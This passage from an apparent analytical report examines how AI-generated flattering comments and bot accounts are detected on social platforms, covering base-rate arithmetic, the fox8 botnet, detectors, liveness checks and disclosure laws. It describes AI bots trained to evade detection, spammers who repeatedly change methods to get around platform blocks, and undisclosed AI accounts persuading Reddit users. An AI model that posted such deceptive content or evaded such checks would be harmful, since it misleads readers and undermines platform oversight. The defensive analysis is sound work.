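| 2% | 80% | 0.01% | 160 | 1 |

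The second row is closer to LinkedIn, where Pangram's figures suggested that roughly a fifth to a quarter of longer comments were AI-generated. Even at that share, half of this detector's flags would be wrong. The third row uses the Kazakh detector's results after the change of cutoff, and the fourth uses Pangram's own false-positive rate. Pangram's rate would make automatic flagging practical, but only if it holds for 20-word comments, and most of the evidence for it comes from longer texts.

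Reducing false positives is therefore far more useful than catching more machine comments. If the detector in the first row caught all 200 machine comments, about 91% of its flags would still be wrong, because it would also flag 1,960 human comments.

### Adding up an account's comments

Detection quickly becomes more reliable when a detector can judge several comments by one account. Suppose that 2% of accounts are automated, which makes the starting odds 1 to 49. The detector in the first row is four times as likely to flag a machine comment as a human one, so each flag quadruples the odds that the account is automated. If the detector flags all of an account's first three comments, the probability that the account is automated is 57%. If it flags all of the first five, the probability is 95%.

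Several flags on one person's comments are much stronger evidence than one flag if the detector's mistakes are independent, but they usually aren't. Someone whose formal style triggers one false flag is likely to trigger another with the next comment, so five flags on that person's comments may be little more informative than one.

Theoretical work supports using more text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that detection is nearly always possible with enough samples, and *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) recommends joining separate posts by the same author when each is too short. However, an early study of a real botnet found that joining posts can backfire.

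Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found the fox8 botnet by searching Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model", which ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. In a sample of 100 accounts that had posted the phrase, about three-quarters appeared to be people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Some of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious websites. This led the researchers to 1,140 accounts, most of which promoted cryptocurrency.

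This method would seldom find a bot that posts flattery, because ChatGPT had little reason to refuse a request for a compliment. Requests for harmful or negative content produced 81% of the revealing tweets. Yang and Menczer warn that such requests were more likely to expose a bot, so the tweets don't show what the network posted most.

OpenAI's text detector rated most of the fox8 accounts as human when the researchers joined each account's tweets into one text. Averaging the scores of individual tweets worked better, and separated the bots from human accounts fairly well in a balanced test. The same method labeled 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts as bots, but when the researchers examined the 250 accounts with the highest scores, only a few looked suspicious.

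Many of the false alarms came from accounts with only one or two very short tweets. "Thank you" and "amen" each scored above 60 out of 100, and the cutoff for flagging an account was 52.7. A detector like this would be particularly bad at judging comments, because thanks are among the most common comments people write. OpenAI later withdrew the detector because it was unreliable.

Newer detectors get much better results on the same botnet. Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged each detector's scores across an account's messages. The best detector ranked a random fox8 account above a random human one 99% of the time, and about 97% of the time with just 20 messages per account. For single messages, the figure was 72%. But the researchers expect more advanced bots to be harder to catch, because the fox8 bots were early ones and had exposed themselves by accident. They also say nobody should use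 their models to ban accounts automatically, because the models sometimes mistake people for bots.

*TRACE-Bot* goes beyond the text. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, combined three kinds of information about an account:

- Its profile, including its age, description and number of followers.
- The order in which it posts, reposts and replies. The software compresses this sequence like a computer file, and a repetitive routine shrinks more than a varied one.
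- Fast-DetectGPT's scores for its tweets, along with those of a second text detector, summarized by measures such as the average and the maximum.

In tests, the system correctly classified 98.46% of accounts on fox8 and 97.50% on simulated bots. Removing the tweet data made little difference. Accuracy fell to 98.03% on fox8, a difference of two of the 456 test accounts, and rose to 98.45% on the simulated bots. With the profile alone, the system did as well on fox8 as with all the data, and reached 99.00% on the simulated bots.

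This result may partly reflect how the fox8 dataset was assembled. Its human accounts came from collections that other researchers had gathered years before ChatGPT, while its bots were one operator's crypto accounts from 2023. A classifier can separate the two groups by learning differences between the collections, without learning anything that would help it detect another operator's bots. A flattering account on Substack or LinkedIn, for example, might have an ordinary profile and post nothing about crypto.

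The base-rate problem also remains when few accounts are automated. Wang and colleagues' precision and recall figures on fox8 imply that the system wrongly flagged four of 228 people. At the same error rates, if 2% of 10,000 accounts were automated, it would correctly flag about 197 of them and wrongly flag about 172 people.

### Links between accounts

The fox8 accounts were easier to recognize as a group than individually. They followed one another in unusually regular numbers, promoted the same websites and replied to each other. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to another was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% among other accounts that had mentioned AI language models. Botometer, which judged accounts one at a time, rated nearly all the fox8 accounts as human.

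A network that trades compliments could leave similar traces. If the same 20 accounts praise each other's posts within minutes, the pattern will be odd even if every comment looks natural. However, this pattern is evidence of coordination rather than automation, because groups of people who trade replies to gain reach would also produce it, and a close circle of fan-fiction writers might too. Searching for it also won't catch an operator who runs one account and compliments only strangers.

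### People and software together

People and software could make up for each other's mistakes if they noticed different things. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, using data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network. The network had 305 accounts, 80 of them bots that had learned to adjust their behavior to avoid detection. The bots promoted political and scientific views, and participants reported accounts they suspected.

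People and software tended to flag different accounts, with agreement little better than chance. Participants' reports were more often correct than existing detectors' flags, but 228 accounts, including 38 bots, received no reports. After the researchers trained the detectors on data from the experiment, the best combination of detectors alone was right 77.7% of the time. Adding the human reports raised this to 79.5% and increased the share of flags that were correct from 83.1% to 87.1%.

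The gain is real but small. La Gatta and colleagues report a larger gain for another combination, with an F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of 0.801. That score can't be right as printed, because it must lie between the precision and recall, which are reported as 0.741 and 0.746. The researchers also gave more weight to participants who had proved good at spotting bots. A site could do this only if it checked a sample of each person's reports.

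People would probably contribute less to the system when the bots are flattering. In the Bot or Not game, players missed friendly bots more often than hostile ones, and readers have little reason to report a compliment.

### Praise as a warning sign

Machine comments on Reddit seem to express more admiration than human ones, so a detector could count praise as evidence that a comment is machine-written. In a single comment, though, praise would be weak evidence. Suppose that 2% of comments are machine-written, and that strong praise appears in 30% of those and 15% of human ones. A comment containing strong praise would then have about a 4% chance of being machine-written.

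A more careful version would count only excessive praise, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did with chatbots' answers, but it would have to judge how good each post is. People also praise their friends' weak work out of kindness. An account's whole history would again be better evidence than a single comment.

Treating praise as a sign of machine writing would cast more suspicion on some groups than others, such as polite people and readers on sites like AO3, where encouragement is the custom. Treating low toxicity as a further sign could encourage commenters to be ruder so that they look more human.

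Bao and colleagues warn that detectors based on language models may wrongly flag more text by non-native English speakers. This is likely because these writers use more common words and set phrases, which are easy for a model to predict. Set phrases are also a safe way to compliment someone in a language one doesn't know well. A comment like "Thank you for sharing this valuable insight" could therefore be suspected both because its wording is predictable and because it is warm.

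People who use writing aids pose a different problem. If someone reads a post, likes it and has a chatbot turn a few rough notes into good English, a detector may correctly identify the comment as machine-written. It would still be wrong to conclude that nobody read the post or that the praise is insincere, and a more accurate detector wouldn't prevent that mistake.

### Judging what a comment adds

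A site could instead judge whether a comment contributes anything, whoever wrote it. A moderator or software would ignore the compliments and anything repeated from the post, then look at what is left. A correction, a relevant question, a counterexample or a personal experience would count in the comment's favor. The comment about Trevor's "strong point" would do poorly, since little would be left except the advertisement and the claim to have abandoned slow blogs.

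This approach avoids the base-rate problem described above, because calling a person's empty comment empty is not a false positive, and nobody has to prove that they are human. It also treats writing aids sensibly, since a reader's correction is just as useful after a chatbot has fixed the grammar. If a machine comment adds a correct and relevant point, as some of those Parfenov collected did, readers may benefit from it.

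The main weakness of ranking comments by what they add to a post is that a machine can make up something to add. The "we" stories in Parfenov's comments looked like experience, and a test that rewards anecdotes would encourage operators to invent more of them. Checking whether a story happened is much harder than checking whether a comment repeats the post. Readers might also mistake a high-ranked comment for the view of a real person, so an account's behavior would still matter in deciding how much to trust its comments.

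The standard also disadvantages sincere thanks. "This made me cry on the bus" adds nothing to an argument, but it may be the comment a fan-fiction author most wants to receive. A site for technical questions could reasonably rank such comments lower, but doing so on the fan-fiction site AO3 would defeat much of the purpose of its comments. The standard has to fit the site, and it suits ranking better than deletion. A polite reader whose thank-you appears below a correction loses some visibility, which is much less harmful than being publicly accused of being a bot.

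## What platforms and laws do about it

LinkedIn shows suspected machine comments lower in the thread, X deletes accounts that automate replies, and Reddit asks suspicious accounts to prove that a person is using them. California and the European Union also require some automated accounts to identify themselves, but most flattering comments seem to fall outside both laws.

### Showing comments lower down

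In November 2026, LinkedIn added classifiers that rate how relevant each comment is and mark suspected AI comments as less valuable, so fewer of them appear near the top in the default order. Hutchinson reports that LinkedIn also changed its notifications, so that posters hear only about what Hari Srinivasan, the chief product officer, calls "high-quality comments you're likely to care about".

The change to notifications may hurt operators more than the new order does, because a poster who is never notified of a compliment won't answer it or follow the account that left it.

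Srinivasan said that views of "slop comments" had fallen by more than 20% in testing, and that everyone would get the changes soon. If the drop is close to 20%, an operator can make up for it by posting 25% more comments. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid 0.7 cents per comment in their advertising test. At that price, the extra comments would cost less than 0.2 cents for each original comment.

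The 20% is LinkedIn's own figure, and its meaning depends on how the company decided which comments were slop. If LinkedIn counted only the comments its classifiers flagged, the figure leaves out every machine-generated comment they missed. It would also count as a success any bland thank-you from a real reader that the classifiers pushed down.

Such mistakes do less damage in a ranking system than when a platform deletes accounts. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged comment really is machine-written, *b* the benefit of acting against a machine comment and *c* the harm of acting against a human one. Acting does more good than harm if

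*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or *p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*).

If deleting a real person's account does 20 times as much harm as deleting a bot does good, a platform should be at least 95% sure before deleting an account. Moving a comment down the thread does less good, but it also does much less harm, because the person keeps the account and people can still read the comment. If the harm of moving a person's comment about equals the benefit of moving a bot's, 50% is enough. Because machine comments are a minority on most sites, even a fairly good detector can be wrong on about half of the comments it flags. Such a detector might be just accurate enough for ranking comments, but it is far too inaccurate for deleting accounts.

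People may never learn that a platform has down-ranked their comments, whereas they would notice a deleted account at once and could complain. Since a detector tends to repeat its mistakes on the same formal or formulaic writers, those writers could be penalized slightly in one thread after another.

### Blocking software and deleting accounts

X first tried to stop automated replies before they appeared. From February 23, 2026, software using its API could reply to a post only if the post's author had mentioned the software's account or quoted one of its posts. Cubbins (2026) expected scripts that spam popular posts to "completely fail" under the new rule. But X exempted customers on its Enterprise plan and what it calls public utility apps. The rule also covered only the API, so a program could still get around it by clicking through the ordinary website as a person would.

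Five months later, X was still finding automated replies and removed 42,000 accounts for posting them. Search Engine Journal collected the posts that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote during the campaign. He wrote that one spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. When another user pointed out that spammers had begun producing replies with Grok, X's own chatbot, Bier answered that X had blocked that method the day before. He said X took 12 to 18 hours to respond and that the same problem would have lasted months at the old Twitter.

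Forty changes in six months is about one every four and a half days. If each method worked for 12 to 18 hours, the spammer could post for 20 to 30 days out of roughly 180. The total would be higher if X took longer to block some of the earlier methods. A few weeks of posting may well be worth the effort when each reply costs almost nothing.

All of these figures come from Bier, who had good reason to present the campaign as a success. The number of accounts removed doesn't show what share of the bots X caught. One user quoted in The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) wrote that it felt as if there were "millions more left". This is only one user's impression, but X published nothing that contradicts it.

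The campaign also flagged real users. One told Bier that X had marked their account as spam and reinstated it about 12 hours after they asked for a review. The user wondered whether the reason was that they had recently called an app a scam, which is criticism rather than excessive praise.

In September, *X Is Fighting AI Bots, but Real Users Are Getting Caught Too* (Ngugi, 2026) described the case of Paul Graham, an essayist who co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator. Graham found that X was hiding 34 of the 59 replies to one of his posts because it suspected spam. Bier, who stepped down as head of product in August, said that 95% of those replies came from language-model bots. If he meant the hidden ones, about 32 were from bots and two from people.

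Two mistakes in 34 may be tolerable when the platform only hides a reply. If X had been equally accurate when it deleted the 42,000 accounts, about 2,100 of them would have belonged to real people. Nobody outside X knows the actual error rate, and the company may have required stronger evidence before deleting an account.

Ngugi also describes the replies as "polished, agreeable comments that say very little". Bier's statements about the campaign hardly mention tone, so this journalist's description is the best indication that some of the accounts were posting something like flattery, but it doesn't measure how many did.

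Reddit deletes far more accounts than X did in July. It removes about 100,000 a day, often before any user sees them, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Reddit said in July its updated AI systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. Both are Reddit's own figures, and they cover all kinds of spam. The second figure covers only the updated systems, and Reddit probably removes many accounts before they post anything, which would explain why there are fewer posts than accounts.

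### Taking away the reward

A spammer who changes methods 40 times evidently expects to earn something. X had already stopped paying for replies and banned the InfoFi apps in January, and in July it tightened the rules of its revenue-sharing program again. It now removes accounts from the program if they ask for engagement three or more times, for example by promising to follow everyone who replies, and it may also suspend them. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that X uses Grok to find these accounts.

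This rule would miss most flattering comments, because a compliment contains no explicit request. It should work better against posts that invite empty replies.

It is hard to tell how much ending the payments has helped. Ngugi writes that generic replies posted to earn crypto tokens dropped sharply after the July purge. But X had already cut off the apps that paid for them in January, so if the payments were the main cause, most of the drop should have come in the winter. Some accounts may have kept posting in the hope of new schemes. Deleting accounts may also have worked better than ending the payments.

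X can't cancel payments that somebody else makes, either. Bier said most of the 42,000 accounts were hoping for promotion deals with AI companies, which they can arrange privately. LinkedIn has the same problem with a consultant who comments to attract clients. It can at most make the comments less visible, so that they bring in less business.

### Checking that a person is present

In October 2026, X began asking suspicious accounts to pass a "liveness check". *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (MediaPost, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "unusual or automated-looking activity" can trigger one. The user submits a selfie video or uses Apple's face or fingerprint recognition. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that waving a hand at the camera will soon be enough.

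Reddit had announced a similar policy in March. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that checks would be "rare" and that Reddit might restrict accounts that failed. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, the first checks use Face ID and passkeys. A passkey is a login credential that the user unlocks on a phone or computer, usually with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.

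A passkey suggests that somebody performed a physical action, but it can't show that two accounts belong to different people. PPC Land (2026) reports that Reddit is therefore also considering services such as World ID, which uses biometric data to establish that someone is a unique person without asking for a name. World ID comes from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Reddit would use government ID only where the law requires it, and Huffman calls that the "least preferred" option.

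These checks should hurt large networks most. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that a fake X account cost 1.3 cents. If passing a check takes 30 seconds of work at $10 an hour, it adds about 8 cents, which makes the account roughly seven times as expensive. A network of 10,000 accounts would need more than 80 hours of camera checks, and X could repeat them the next month.

A 30-second liveness check barely inconveniences someone with a single account. The person behind the admiring Substack account could pass one and then hand the account back to the software. The check establishes that a human was holding the phone at that moment, but not whether anyone read the essay before praising it.

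Checks may trouble innocent users most. PPC Land describes Reddit users who fear that a false flag would force them to hand over biometric data or lose their accounts. One said they had already lost an Instagram account this way, and that sending in videos of themselves had not restored it.

Reddit also plans to treat users' remarks about suspected bots as evidence, including informal ones in the comments. Assenmacher and colleagues found that people on Twitter often call an opponent a bot simply to insult them, so users could turn the system against someone with unpopular views. A bot that compliments everyone would attract few accusations of being a bot.

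### Labels

Reddit now labels accounts that use automation in ways it permits. In his announcement, titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", Huffman promised that anyone who saw the label would know they were "interacting with a machine, not a person". Social Media Today traces the policy to the backlash against a University of Zurich experiment, published in April 2025, in which undisclosed AI accounts tried to change Reddit users' minds on divisive topics. The bots were more persuasive than people, and users were furious that nobody had told them.

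Reddit uses two labels for automated accounts. "Developer Platform App" marks software built with Reddit's own tools, and "App" marks other automated accounts that developers have registered or Reddit has identified. Help Net Security reports that from March 31, 2026 the labels appear on account profiles instead of on the apps' content, but Social Media Today describes the label as part of the username. Many readers would miss a label that appears only on the profile, because people rarely open a commenter's profile before reading a comment.

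The operators who register their bots will mostly be those with nothing to hide, such as those whose bots enforce a community's rules. An operator whose compliments work only if they seem to come from a human reader won't register, so Reddit has to find those bots itself. Labeling registered bots could make covert ones slightly more convincing, if people assume that an account without a label belongs to a person.

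Reddit's policy doesn't cover AI-written text that a person posts. Huffman called such writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)" and left each community to set its own rules. The exemption protects people who use a chatbot to improve their English, but also someone who manually posts fifty generated compliments a day.

Communities that want stricter rules are getting software to enforce them. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes the new Rules Hub, an optional tool in which a language model judges whether a post or comment violates the "intent" of a community's rule. Moderators choose whether the tool flags suspected violations or removes them automatically. Reddit had tested it in more than 700 communities by August 2026. A technical forum could write a rule against comments that only repeat and praise the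 post, which older keyword filters would struggle to enforce. A language model may not be able to tell empty praise from sincere thanks, so flagging would be safer than automatic removal.

### Disclosure laws

California's bot-disclosure law took effect on July 1, 2019. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about a message's content, if the purpose is to encourage a sale or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. An account counts as a bot only if practically none of its activity comes from a person. The law doesn't require platforms to look for violations.

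An automated account that hides what it is and recommends a debt-relief service could easily break this law. One that praises essays to gain followers or build a believable history probably doesn't, because it isn't selling anything yet, even if its operator plans to advertise from it later. If a person approves each comment, the account may not legally be a bot.

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act apply from August 2, 2026, and cover more kinds of AI use. Companies that supply AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This seems to cover a service that automatically replies to strangers. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a tool that drafts a comment for its customer to post, since the tool interacts with the customer, who already knows it is AI.

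Suppliers of systems that generate text must also mark the output so that software can recognize it as artificial. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving suppliers more time to meet this requirement for systems already on the market. The deadline makes little difference for short comments, because any mark stored alongside the text disappears when someone pastes the words into a comment box. A watermark hidden in the choice of words needs more than 20 words to be reliable, for much the same reason that detectors do.

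The operator's own duty is narrower. Someone who uses AI in a professional capacity must disclose AI-generated text if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A comment praising a stranger's holiday photos is almost certainly exempt because it doesn't inform the public about such matters. Violations of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, though these might deter a large software company more than an anonymous operator whom regulators can't find.

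### Platforms with bots of their own

Companies that fight automated comments also run bots or supply tools for generating text. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X launches API for business chatbot accounts* that, a month after removing the 42,000 accounts, X released an API that lets brands build automated agents to answer customers. In his October article on the liveness check, he suggests that these bot accounts may have made X's problem worse. LinkedIn users had complained that text from AI tools, including the company's own, was overwhelming the feed. Weibo runs its own comment bot, and posts that it answered drew 23% more comments.

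A platform can benefit from a machine-generated comment even if nobody at the company planned it. The comment may bring the poster back to the site, and any reply adds to the activity that the platform can show advertisers. Effective measures against such comments would therefore lower some of the company's usage figures, at least for a while.

X says that its mission is to provide "an authentic pulse on humanity", and that using AI to engage with users "without a human in the loop" goes against it. Taken literally, this would also rule out Grok's automated replies and the brands' agents. The February API rule is easier to defend because it allows an automated reply when the post's author has in effect invited it. Someone who asks Grok a question or contacts a company wants an answer, but the recipient of a flattering machine comment didn't ask for one. The exemption for Enterprise customers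 weakens that principle, because some businesses can pay for a plan on which the rule doesn't apply.

X has also defended AI writing by saying that people like it. Its Community Notes feature lets users add corrections to misleading posts, and AI contributors now write many of the notes. Keith Coleman, a vice president at X, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", and pointed to the growing number that appear on the site. That number could also be growing because the AI writers submit more notes, and a correction is useful in a way that a bot's compliment is not.

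Reddit says its voting system and volunteer moderators have always had to deal with low-quality writing. Huffman said, "Before there was AI slop, there was slop." But the votes are less reassuring than he implies, because machine comments in La Cava and colleagues' data usually scored about as well as human ones, and nearly always scored higher where there was a reliable difference.

Platforms also have a commercial reason to act. Reddit earned $690 million from advertising in the last quarter of 2025, and PPC Land points out that advertisers and the AI companies that train on Reddit's content both depend on its conversations being real. Hutchinson argues that LinkedIn has a similar incentive, because AI chatbots are more likely to refer people to sites that vet their users.

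It is hard to tell from removal counts which interest is stronger, since a platform can delete 100,000 accounts a day while the number of machine comments keeps rising. A better measure would be the machine-written share of the comments people see, estimated from random samples taken before and after each new rule. The samples would have to include comments from the platform's own tools, and outside researchers would need to check them.
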